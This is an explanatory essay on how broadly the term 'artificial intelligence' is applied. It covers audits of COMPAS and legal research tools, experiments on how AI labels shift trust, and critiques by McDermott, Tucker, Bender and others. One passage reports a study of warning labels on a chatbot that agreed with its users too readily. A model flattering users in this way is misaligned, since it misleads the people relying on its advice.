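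Moore's *Data, Algorithms, Fairness, and Justice* reproduces their results. The two-input rule was right 66.8 percent of the time and COMPAS 65.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Their mistakes were also similar. COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.8 percent of the black defendants who were not arrested again and 23.5 percent of the white ones. The two-input rule did so for 45.6 and 25.3 percent.

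Dressel and Farid also asked paid online workers to make the predictions from short descriptions, and found the workers about as accurate as COMPAS. This part of the study drew the most criticism. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the descriptions contained almost only relevant facts, while a judge has to pick these out from a lot of other material. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

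Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. They got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid under similar conditions, but the prediction tools did better than people in three other datasets. In one test they used a different risk-assessment tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants fuller descriptions. The half of offenders that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest included 74 percent of those who later returned to prison. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58 percent, only slightly better than picking at random.

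The critics were therefore largely right about human judgment, but that doesn't show that COMPAS is better than the simple rule. Lin and colleagues' own logistic regression was 68 percent accurate on the original data, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. In the test that included the LSI-R, the regression found 80 percent of the returning prisoners and the LSI-R found 74 percent. Holsinger and colleagues do usefully point out that few of the answers COMPAS collects about a defendant's changing circumstances affect the overall risk score, so describing the comparison as "137 inputs against two" exaggerates how complicated the score is.

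Lin and colleagues' data also show that a high accuracy rate can be misleading. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time when predicting arrests for violent crime. But only 11 percent of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so someone could also be right 89 percent of the time by predicting that nobody would be. On the original task, where 48 percent of the sample reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 52 percent of the time. COMPAS does better than that, but according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel concluded that neither people nor the software predicts reoffending well.

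The defendants in the Broward County data were arrested in 2013 and 2014, so the figures may not hold for current versions of COMPAS or for other places. *Algorithmic fairness* notes that judges and parole boards increasingly rely on such scores.

### Legal research assistants

An auditor can check a sepsis alert or risk score by comparing its number with a recorded outcome, but checking a legal research assistant requires someone to read the several paragraphs it writes.

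In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three products from the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to the publishers' databases. They wrote 202 legal questions and fixed their method in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. The answers to some questions depended on the court or the date. Other questions contained a mistake, to check whether the software's answers would repeat it. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

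The legal products first search a database for relevant documents and then give them to a language model, which writes the answer. This makes invented cases less likely, though some of the marketing suggested it would eliminate them. The search can still return the wrong document, and the model can misread the right one, for example by presenting a lawyer's argument as the court's decision. The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it, so the team's hallucination rates include answers that cite real cases.

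Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, Westlaw's research assistant on 33 percent, and GPT-4 on 43 percent. A tool with a low hallucination rate can still often fail to answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. Lexis+ AI was much more useful, giving correct and properly supported answers to about 65 percent.

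The 2024 rates also can't be taken as the error rates of today's software, because the publishers have since updated their products and added agents that can search several times before answering.

### Narrow and general tools, reliable and unreliable results

COMPAS and the first sepsis model are both narrow and unreliable, but Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows that a narrow tool can be reliable. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength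 about as well. It still makes mistakes, but forecasters can depend on it more than on most of the alternatives.

General-purpose models also vary in reliability. Proofs from the theorem-proving agents are very dependable once Lean has accepted them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score so far, and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

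| | Reliable at the task | Unreliable at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow tool** | Google DeepMind's hurricane model | COMPAS; the first version of Epic's sepsis alert |
| **General-purpose model** | Agents whose proofs Lean has checked | Agents doing whole freelance projects |

A general-purpose model can be reliable or unreliable depending on the task, partly because some results are easier to check than others. The proof checker Lean rejects an agent's faulty proofs, but no program can check whether a client will like a design. The Remote Labor Index also counts a result as a failure if it falls slightly short of a professional's work, even if a client could have used most of it. The score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so these agents may not stay unreliable for long.

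Whether a tool is assistive is a separate question from whether it is reliable. Human forecasters use the hurricane model and decide what to publish, sepsis alerts go to doctors and nurses, and COMPAS scores go to judges. All three tools are therefore assistive, although their reliability differs greatly. Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee a real check on the tool. Raji and colleagues describe a formula that Idaho used to limit disability benefits. Its developers had to discard two-thirds of the records behind it because of errors, yet officials who heard appeals said that questioning a result was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

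An audit can show that a tool misses most cases, or does no better than a rule with two inputs, and a hospital or court can act on that. But it can't settle what to call the tool. Two people can agree on every figure in the sepsis studies and still disagree about whether the alert is AI, because only one of them thinks reliability belongs in the definition. Wong and colleagues mostly call Epic's product a "sepsis prediction model", but the choice of name doesn't affect their finding that 87 percent of the patients it flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis.

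## What the label makes people expect and trust

A hospital that knows how often its sepsis alert is wrong can ignore what the seller calls the product. Most people who buy or use software don't have such figures and rely partly on the description. Critics of the broad use of "AI" worry that the label leads them to expect too much. Researchers have tested this by giving the same system different names and comparing how people respond.

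### One system under several names

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with English speakers, most of them in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program", and rated the technology it named on several scales. To rate competence, for example, they judged whether the technology had great potential and could adapt to changing situations.

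In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system that makes decisions without human intervention. Some read that it told a factory worker which machine part to check, based on past breakdowns. The others read that it rated a customer service worker's performance, based on the content and tone of his calls. Each participant saw one of six names for the system or read about a human manager instead.

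| Term | Competence (1–5), first experiment | Trust to evaluate Chris's work (1–7), second experiment | Trust to assign maintenance work (1–7), second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
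| Human manager | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People considered AI more competent than a statistical model, by about half a point out of five. But they trusted AI less than anything else on the list to evaluate Chris's work, and 1.2 points less than the statistical model on a seven-point scale. That is about one standard deviation, which is a lot for a change of a few words. When the system only assigned maintenance work, people trusted AI slightly more than the statistical model.

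These results don't show that "AI" sounds uniquely impressive. "Computer program" and "computer" (4.23) scored slightly higher on competence, although chance could explain both differences. Langer and colleagues also asked the first group how well the system would do compared with a person on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no detectable difference to the answers. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

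The first experiment gave people only a term, so they may have pictured different things. "Computer" can bring to mind a laptop that does many jobs, while "decision support system" may bring nothing to mind. These ratings describe what a word suggests, which isn't quite the same as the word's effect when a seller puts it on a particular product. The second experiment comes closer to measuring that effect, because it changed the system's name but kept its job the same. Even so, the word "sophisticated" may explain some of the statistical model's advantage.

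The system's task affected trust more than its name did. Average trust in AI was about 2.5 points higher when it assigned maintenance than when it evaluated Chris, roughly twice the largest difference between any two names. Langer and colleagues also expect the name to matter less when people know more about a system, such as that it was right in 95 percent of tests, but they didn't check this.

### How AI can sound capable and untrustworthy

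People can rate AI high on ability and low on trust without contradiction. The competence questions were mostly about what the technology could do in general, while the trust question was about whether it would do one particular job well.

"Artificial intelligence" also scored highest of the ten terms on human-like qualities, such as having intentions or a mind of its own. Its average was only 2.39 out of five, so people leaned towards denying that it had them. Employees may dislike being judged by something human-like more than being judged by a formula, though Langer and colleagues did not test this explanation. The competence and trust ratings came from different people, so they don't show that the same person holds both opinions.

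The label "AI" can lower trust even when people like what the AI produces. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) compared health texts by people with texts by a language model, and labeled each one "human" or "AI" regardless of who had written it. Readers trusted the language model's texts more (an average score of 3.85, against 3.62 for the human texts), but they trusted texts labeled "AI" less (3.67, against 3.80 for those labeled "human"). They gave the highest score, 3.92, to the language model's texts when these were labeled "human". The study measured trust and not accuracy, so these figures don't show that readers were wrong to be wary.

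*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, an AI label made online text seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy the text discussed. The study compares AI with human authors. A company deciding whether to call its software "AI" or "statistics" faces a different choice, because customers will know either way that a machine is doing the work.

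### Whether people follow the advice

A misleading name does less harm if people use the system the same way regardless. In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) therefore measured how much people followed advice. Participants in two online experiments received advice while making numerical predictions and had a financial incentive to do well. When labels made the human advisers sound more expert, participants followed their advice more, although its content was the same. Labels such as "artificial intelligence" and "statistical model" changed what participants said about the algorithms, but Leffrang and Mueller found no comparable effect on how much participants followed the algorithms' advice.

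This null result is evidence against the idea that people will defer to a statistical model once somebody calls it AI. It can't rule out a small effect, but the labels for human advisers did change behaviour, so the method could detect some effects.

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, found that a system's name affected behaviour. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the advice. If someone guesses that a share will cost 100 dollars, sees advice of 120 dollars, and changes the guess to 105, the weight is (105 − 100) / (120 − 100) = 0.25. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

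In the first study, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from systems with various names. The two tasks were predicting share prices and measuring romantic attraction. In the second study, 568 people each saw one name and one task. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely, for both tasks.

The two sets of findings are compatible. "Algorithm" and "chatbot" suggest different kinds of program, and anyone who has seen a chatbot make things up has some reason to trust its share tips less. "AI" and "statistical model" can describe the same program, so the choice between them gives people less information.

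A label that makes a specific claim can also affect behaviour. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five studies in which 1,167 participants, who had financial incentives, could use an algorithm for a financial or healthcare task. They used it more when a label said it was learning. This is sensible if the algorithm does improve with time.

People who already know they are using AI may not respond to the label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that agreed with its users too readily. Among 2,610 participants, a plain notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect compared with no label. Two stronger warnings, one about the chatbot's sycophancy and one about its impact, each lowered trust in its performance by about 0.11 standard deviations but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

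### An ordinary mouse with imaginary AI

Patients sometimes feel better after a sham treatment because they believe in it, which is called the placebo effect. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar effect in software. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people solved word puzzles, in some cases falsely believing that an adaptive AI system was helping them. People expected to do better with the supposed help, and this belief persisted after they finished the puzzles.

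von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried this with a computer mouse. Some companies already sell "AI-assisted" mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In the experiment, 28 students used the same wired office mouse under three descriptions, in varying order. One was simply a normal mouse. Another supposedly had "predictive AI" that steadied the cursor and sped up long movements. The third supposedly adjusted the cursor by measuring the student's heart rate and perspiration through a sensor under the left hand. The researchers even staged a connection error to make the story more convincing, and no student suspected a trick.

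They measured performance with Fitts' law, which Paul Fitts published in 1954 and which predicts how long people take to reach a target. The difficulty of a target is ID = log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W its width. A button 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16) = 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises the difficulty to 5 bits. The time people need rises almost linearly with difficulty, and in this experiment each extra bit added about 0.2 seconds.

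Throughput is difficulty divided by time, in bits per second. To account for accuracy, the researchers replaced each target's real width with one based on how widely the clicks were scattered, so someone who rushes and clicks inaccurately doesn't get a high score just for being fast.

| Measure | Ordinary mouse | Supposed predictive AI | Supposed biosensor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
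| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Perceived usability (0–100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

The stories about AI raised expectations by about two points out of seven, but the students were no faster or more accurate, and they did not find the task significantly easier. They rated the usability of the biosensor version ten points lower. The difference between the three versions was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.02) but not in the one von Felten and colleagues relied on (p = 0.10), which suits the uneven distribution of the ratings better. The supposed AI did not appear to improve the ratings, and it may have lowered them. With only 28 students, the experiment could also have missed small effects on speed or accuracy.

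The mouse experiment is weaker evidence about the word "AI" itself. The students heard a detailed false story about software that would help them, then predicted how well they would do compared with the other versions. Anyone who believed the story should have expected to do better, and might have expected the same improvement if the researchers had called the software "cursor correction". The researchers would have needed a version with the same story but without "AI" to isolate the word's effect. The word-puzzle experiments have the same problem, because they compared supposed AI help with no help.

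Other placebo studies have had mixed results. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Agnes Kloft and colleagues in which supposed AI support made people react faster, and even a negative description of the AI did not lower their expectations. They also cite research in which people felt more immersed in computer games when they believed the games used AI. In the word-puzzle experiments, by contrast, people's actual performance did not change.

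A label changes opinions more easily than behaviour, probably for several reasons. Before people use a tool, most of what they know about it comes from the description. Once they have moved the mouse or compared some advice with their own estimate, they have better evidence. Believing that a mouse will help also doesn't make anyone's hand steadier. And people risk nothing by rating a system highly in a questionnaire, while following bad advice can cost them money.

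Inflated expectations can still do harm, because people usually pay for a product before they use it. Von Felten and colleagues point out that in workplaces and public services, the people who use a tool often have no part in choosing it. A manager could buy software because of the label and never find out that it makes no difference.

### False claims to use AI, or not to

Companies can mislead customers by falsely denying that they use AI, as well as by falsely claiming to use it. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine choosing a health insurer that said it did or did not use AI. In the scenario, the customer then fell ill and the insurer paid less than the customer expected. Participants then learned whether the company had in fact used AI to calculate the coverage, and rated their attitude towards the company from 1 to 7.

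| | It really used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It said it used AI** | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| **It said it did not use AI** | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare each false claim with an identically worded true claim. An insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12, while one that truthfully denied it scored 3.39, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations. An insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored almost the same as one that truthfully claimed it. Willingness to renew the policy followed much the same pattern. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that customers punish companies for hiding their use of AI but not for falsely claiming to use it.

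The same figures look different if one compares companies that did the same thing. Neither insurer in the right-hand column used AI, but the one that falsely claimed to scored almost a full point lower than the other. The false claim appeared to make no difference only when that insurer was compared with one that really used AI, which was also unpopular. Of the two insurers that did use AI, the one that lied about it scored 0.37 points lower.

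Every insurer that claimed or used AI got a poor rating, which suggests that much of the effect comes from people's dislike of AI in health insurance and not from the lie. Consistent with this explanation, participants felt more betrayed by the insurer that was honest about using AI (an average of 5.06 on a seven-point scale) than by the one that was honest about not using it (4.37).

The experiment used one scenario, about an industry that participants already disliked and a payment that disappointed them. People might react differently to a photo app. But the results show that "AI" isn't always a flattering label, and that an insurer could have good commercial reasons to avoid it.

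### What the public takes "AI" to mean

In a British survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, 42 percent of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25 percent thought it meant robots. Few people had used anything like ChatGPT at the time.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, after chatbots became popular, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses the 11,790 answers. The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10 percent), a brain (10 percent), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Rarer answers included a child, a genie, a god and a thief.

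Over the period, the share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher or a friend and less likely to compare it to a computer. The comparisons also became warmer but implied slightly less competence. These trends depend on automatic scoring. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher", but someone who gives that answer may only mean that AI explains things well.

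Most of these comparisons fit a chatbot much better than a credit score. Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers into 20 groups, none of which describes software that ranks people by risk or raises an alarm. Yet the AI researchers in the 2019 surveys by Krafft and colleagues readily applied the term to a licence plate reader. If the public mainly thinks of chatbots, buyers of a logistic regression sold as AI may expect something far more versatile. This is only an inference, because Cheng's respondents were describing how AI works, not judging which products deserve the name. People who think of ChatGPT first might still agree that a sepsis alert is AI.

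It's also hard to tell what people mean when they say they do or don't trust AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Some people evidently use AI without trusting it, which is reasonable if they check the results or use it for unimportant tasks. A single figure for trust in "AI" combines opinions about chatbots, medical scans, self-driving cars and whatever else the respondents were thinking of.

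Trust in AI varies a great deal between uses. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 Americans read three short news items in March and April 2024, either all about AI or all about other scientific advances. People trusted the AI advances less in every subject. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

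The news items differed in much more than whether they mentioned AI. On dating, one group read about romantic chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. A person can distrust a chatbot as a partner without distrusting AI in general. The medical items were more alike: one described AI that detects cervical cancer, and the other described a possible treatment for ovarian cancer. They produced by far the smallest difference between groups. The study is therefore better evidence of what people think about particular uses of AI than of how the word affects their trust.

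### Do bad tools damage trust in good ones?

One argument for restricting the name "AI" is that unreliable tools give better ones a bad reputation. This is true only if people who see one system fail trust other systems less, partly because they share the name.

There is good evidence that people generalise from the failures of machines. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on reactions to mistakes by AI in government, for example in allocating benefits. People generalised more from an AI system's failure than from a human's. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans. But comparing machines with humans can't show whether the name matters, because people might have generalised just as much from the failure of a "computer program".

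People also misjudge individual AI systems by assuming that what is easy or hard for humans is easy or hard for AI, according to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). When a system fails at something easy for humans, they expect too little of it on other tasks, and when it succeeds at something hard, they expect too much. For example, a person who can't count the letters in a word would probably be bad at calculus, but a language model that can't may be very good at it. This could explain why a silly error damages a chatbot's reputation so much, but the finding is about one system's performance on different tasks, not the reputation of other systems.

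None of these studies shows that sharing the name "AI" causes the failures of weak tools to lower trust in better ones. To test this, researchers could show people a weak tool failing, calling it "AI" for half of them and "a statistical model" for the rest. Everyone would then decide whether to rely on a better system called AI. If the shared name lowers trust, the people who saw "AI" fail should rely on the better system less than the others do. If both groups rely on it equally, renaming the weak tool would not protect trust in the better one.

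## Proposals to restrict or drop the word, and the replies

Several researchers want to change how people use the term "artificial intelligence", for reasons that don't depend on whether weak tools damage trust in better ones. Some think the term implies that programs have abilities they lack. Others think it groups together systems that have too little in common.

### Wishful names

Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter in 1984, had objected to his colleagues' "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). These are names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. For example, a programmer might write a routine that looks for keywords in a sentence and name it UNDERSTAND. The computer would run it the same way under any other name, but people who read the code may assume that it understands sentences. McDermott thought the programmer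 was the most likely to be fooled.

Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer who had named a routine "UNDERSTAND" should call it G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did part of the work of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this advice and thinks the field still needs it. The advice works well on ELIZA, because someone who saw G0034 turn "You purple me" into a question would have no reason to think it understood anything.

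In a blog post, Paine (2009) describes a related habit that McDermott mocked. A researcher lists the faults of a program's first version, then behaves as though the second version already exists. In both cases, people credit a program with work that nobody has done yet.

Mitchell finds wishful names in the tests as well as the programs. One well-known set of language tests is called "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs scored higher than people on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers now understood language better than humans. But the tests covered only limited skills, and a program could do well by picking up statistical patterns in the questions.

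One defence is that these words are only shorthand. When a DeepMind researcher said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win", his colleagues knew what he meant. Mitchell answers that the public doesn't know what his colleagues know, and that shorthand can shape how experts think without their noticing. Her point about the public is convincing, and her point about experts is plausible, though she gives no test of it.

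A better defence of "artificial intelligence" is that a research field can take its name from its aim. The name "peace studies", for example, doesn't imply that the field has brought about peace. A routine's name is different, because readers expect it to describe what the routine does now. On a product, "AI" works like the name of a routine, so McDermott's complaint applies more strongly to a sales brochure than to a university department. He also wrote that most people in the field were responsible and did good work.

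Replacement names can be wishful too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing a system by its proven capabilities. It also reports a proposal to rename "digital twins", programs that imitate a particular person, as "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind". "Simulation" implies less than "twin", but the new name still includes "AI" and "mind".

### What to say about machines that prove theorems

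*Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021) reports Michael Jordan's objection that systems of the time matched people at low-level pattern recognition but only imitated human intelligence at higher levels. They were far from replacing people in many tasks that need reasoning, knowledge of the world or social interaction. If "intelligence" requires those abilities, it is the wrong word for software that only recognises patterns.

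Jordan did not object to the software itself. In a 2018 essay, he argued for less hype and for developing the field as an engineering discipline centred on people, according to the introduction to *What Is AI?*, a 2021 video conversation between him and Stephen José Hanson. Hanson had written a rebuttal to the essay.

Jordan's description of the systems as "low-level pattern recognition" was much easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 settles a famous problem through a long chain of valid steps. Recognising patterns in earlier proofs may have helped the agents find it, as it helps mathematicians, but Jordan's phrase describes the proof poorly.

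People who reserve "AI" for real intelligence could accept that systems like this qualify. Their use of the term would still be restricted, because it would exclude credit scores and thermostats. But some of these results come from general-purpose models, the same kind of software that makes up court cases. Anyone who accepts these models as AI can't also argue that a chatbot isn't AI because it makes things up.

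Another response is to require more breadth. Mathematics doesn't test social interaction or much practical knowledge of the world, and even the best agents fall short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This caution has a precedent in chess, which turned out to be a poor sign of general ability. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of steady progress towards AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

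The comparison with chess is weaker for the new systems, though. Deep Blue's search was of little use outside games, while the OpenAI model that disproved the geometry conjecture was general-purpose. People who ask for more breadth should also say in advance which results would satisfy them. Otherwise they risk repeating the AI effect, in which an ability stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine has it.

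A third group may say that intelligence depends on how a system works, so a machine without understanding only imitates reasoning, however good its results are. No theorem can refute this, because it isn't a claim about results. But its supporters still have to explain what they would need to find inside a machine to change their minds. "Imitation" is also an odd word for reasoning that produces a valid proof, since the proof is valid however it was produced.

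If people knew only that a system with McDermott's neutral name, G0034, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, they would have to accept that it can do mathematics, but they would not yet have any reason to think that it understands grief. Requiring breadth of ability therefore seems the most defensible way to keep the word's use restricted, because anyone can check which tasks a system does well.

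### Tucker's rules for doing without the term

Emily Tucker's privacy centre at Georgetown stopped using both "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Tucker argues that such terms make technology seem glamorous and discourage people from trying to understand it, which suits the companies and governments that use it. She cites 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies public communication. In her reading, people didn't know what AI was and assumed it was smarter than they were. Some regarded predictive algorithms as a way of seeing into the future and didn't seem to realise that somebody had built them.

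The centre set itself four rules. Its writers say as specifically as possible what a technology does, admit what they can't find out, name the companies responsible, and describe people as acting, never the technology. Tucker's examples show what difference this makes:

| Instead of writing that ... | the centre might write that ... |
|---|---|
| face recognition uses AI | companies use huge data sets to train algorithms to match pictures of faces |
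| employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions | employers use software that its sellers advertise as able to label emotions, and the sellers keep the method secret |
| states use AI to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits | states pay a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program Rekognition |
| a computer does "machine learning" | people do "machine training" |

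The rewritten sentence about emotions is clearly better because it no longer implies that the software works. Readers can learn whom to ask from the one about unemployment benefits. Someone who knows the name Rekognition can also find the American Civil Liberties Union's test of it.

The rules have drawbacks. They make sentences longer, and a reader looking for other research on the subject still has to search for "AI". The rule that only people should be described as acting is also hard to follow when writing about agents. People at Anthropic started and directed the Fermat project, but software wrote most of the proof, and a description that left this out would be less accurate.

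Tucker wrote in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, that computers were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence. That claim is out of date, but her rules don't depend on it, because careful descriptions are useful for strong systems as well as weak ones. She presented the rules as a practice for one organisation and said she didn't want to create a taboo.

### Bender on borrowed credit

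The linguist Emily Bender goes further and denies that "artificial intelligence" has ever named a coherent set of technologies. She lists programs that predict protein shapes, choose moves in Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even if some contain similar parts. Selling them under one name makes them look like a single technology, and a technology that could do all those jobs would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person.

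She connects this with the ELIZA effect. Because chatbots and other products share a name, sellers can use the impression of understanding that chatbots give to make the other products seem more credible. Suppose a company sells landlords a logistic regression that scores prospective tenants. A landlord who has chatted with ChatGPT hears that the score comes from AI and imagines a system that considers each applicant's circumstances, when the software only adds up a few weighted numbers.

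This is a plausible account of how the label misleads people, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bender notes that AI companies received 64 percent of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025. That shows strong demand for AI companies, but not that chatbots persuaded investors to overrate other products, because some of the money went to companies that make chatbots. In experiments on labels, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than a statistical model, but the researchers didn't test whether chatbots were the reason.

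In 2026, Bender's claim about separate systems is still true of most of her examples. A program that predicts protein shapes can't recommend a film, and the hurricane model can't score a tenant.

The claim is wrong about general-purpose models. The same model can translate a letter, write a computer program and draft a proof for Lean. The agents in the Remote Labor Index still fail at many kinds of paid work, but nobody built a separate model for each project.

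Anthropic's agents needed Lean and a special platform to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so the complete system was partly purpose-built, which one could cite in Bender's defence. But the specialised parts organised and checked the work of a model that people also use for ordinary office tasks, and needing those parts for one proof does not stop the model from doing other work.

Bender distinguishes three meanings of "generality" in AI research. The first is that a system works on data its developers didn't use to build it. The second is that a type of algorithm suits many tasks, although people have to train a separate system for each. The third is what researchers may hope for, an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person. None of these quite describes the kind of generality that matters most for today's products, in which a general-purpose model does many tasks after a single course of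 training but may not learn the way people do.

She is also suspicious of the abilities that companies report. Companies often infer these abilities from scores on a limited set of test questions, and a program that predicts likely words may only appear to reason. Mitchell's example of the "language understanding" tests supports this caution. The caution applies less to a proof that Lean has accepted, because the mathematicians wanted the proof itself and nobody has to infer a wider ability from it.

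Bender's main conclusion still holds in a weaker form. General-purpose models are a fairly coherent technology, but the term "AI" still groups them with credit scores and chess programs, which work quite differently. The problem of borrowed prestige may even have grown. When Bender wrote the article in January 2026, she thought sellers were borrowing the prestige of a "parlor trick". The company with the tenant score can now borrow the prestige of systems that have solved famous problems, although those achievements are no evidence that the score works.

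### Should debates name the system?

Wood and colleagues want people to avoid "AI" in debates as far as possible, and would rather talk about large language models, computer vision systems and so on. The systems called AI work in different ways and do different jobs, so a fault in one may be absent from another. A criticism of "AI" in general will therefore be wrong about some of them, and a law based on such a criticism may be unworkable. This argument doesn't depend on the term fooling anyone. They compare AI to electricity, which has so many uses that it makes little sense to be for or against it.

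One can check this by applying some common criticisms to four systems:

| Criticism | Credit score | Minimax chess program | Research assistant | Proof-finding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes up sources | No | No | Yes | Lean rejects references to theorems that don't exist |
| Nobody can easily read the rule it follows | No, it has a few weights | No, people wrote the formula | Yes | Yes, but anyone can inspect the proof |
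| Its records leave out important cases | Yes | No, if people wrote the formula | Possibly | Matters little once Lean accepts the proof |
| People may rely on it without a proper check | Yes | Yes, when they use it for study | Yes | Yes, if nobody reads the statement it proved |

The first two criticisms fit the research assistant very well but don't fit the credit score at all. Someone who rejects a bank's scoring system because "AI hallucinates" is thinking of the wrong system, as is someone who defends it because AI can now prove theorems. Wood and colleagues are clearly right about cases like these.

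The criticism about missing records applies to some very different uses. Wood and colleagues discuss it for software that predicts when machines will need maintenance. The worst failures can destroy a machine along with its data, so the software learns mostly from machines that survived. A lender has a similar problem. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records cover only those it accepted. Both systems have this weakness because they learn from incomplete records, and calling them AI doesn't explain it.

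All four are risky to rely on without a proper check. The failures that Raji and colleagues collected also had similar causes across face recognition, search engines and benefit formulas. A general word is useful for describing such patterns. Wood and colleagues accept that different approaches may share some features, but warn against assuming that a problem affects all of them. A less drastic rule would allow "AI" only in claims that are true of everything the speaker would call AI.

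Naming the technique is not always enough either. The research assistant and the proof-finding agent both rely on large language models, but the agent is far more dependable because Lean checks its work. Wood and colleagues add that a system of another kind may have a language model inside it. They also say that whether a system's use is acceptable usually depends more on the setting and the limits on its use than on the system itself. A lawyer learns much more from "a language model that answers legal questions from a database of cases" than from "a large language model".

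The description should also include a version or a date. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues wrote that there was good reason to doubt that AI would transform research, except perhaps through very narrow systems. By that autumn, general-purpose models had solved open problems in mathematics. A claim about named models at a particular time is easier to check, and readers can see when it has gone out of date.

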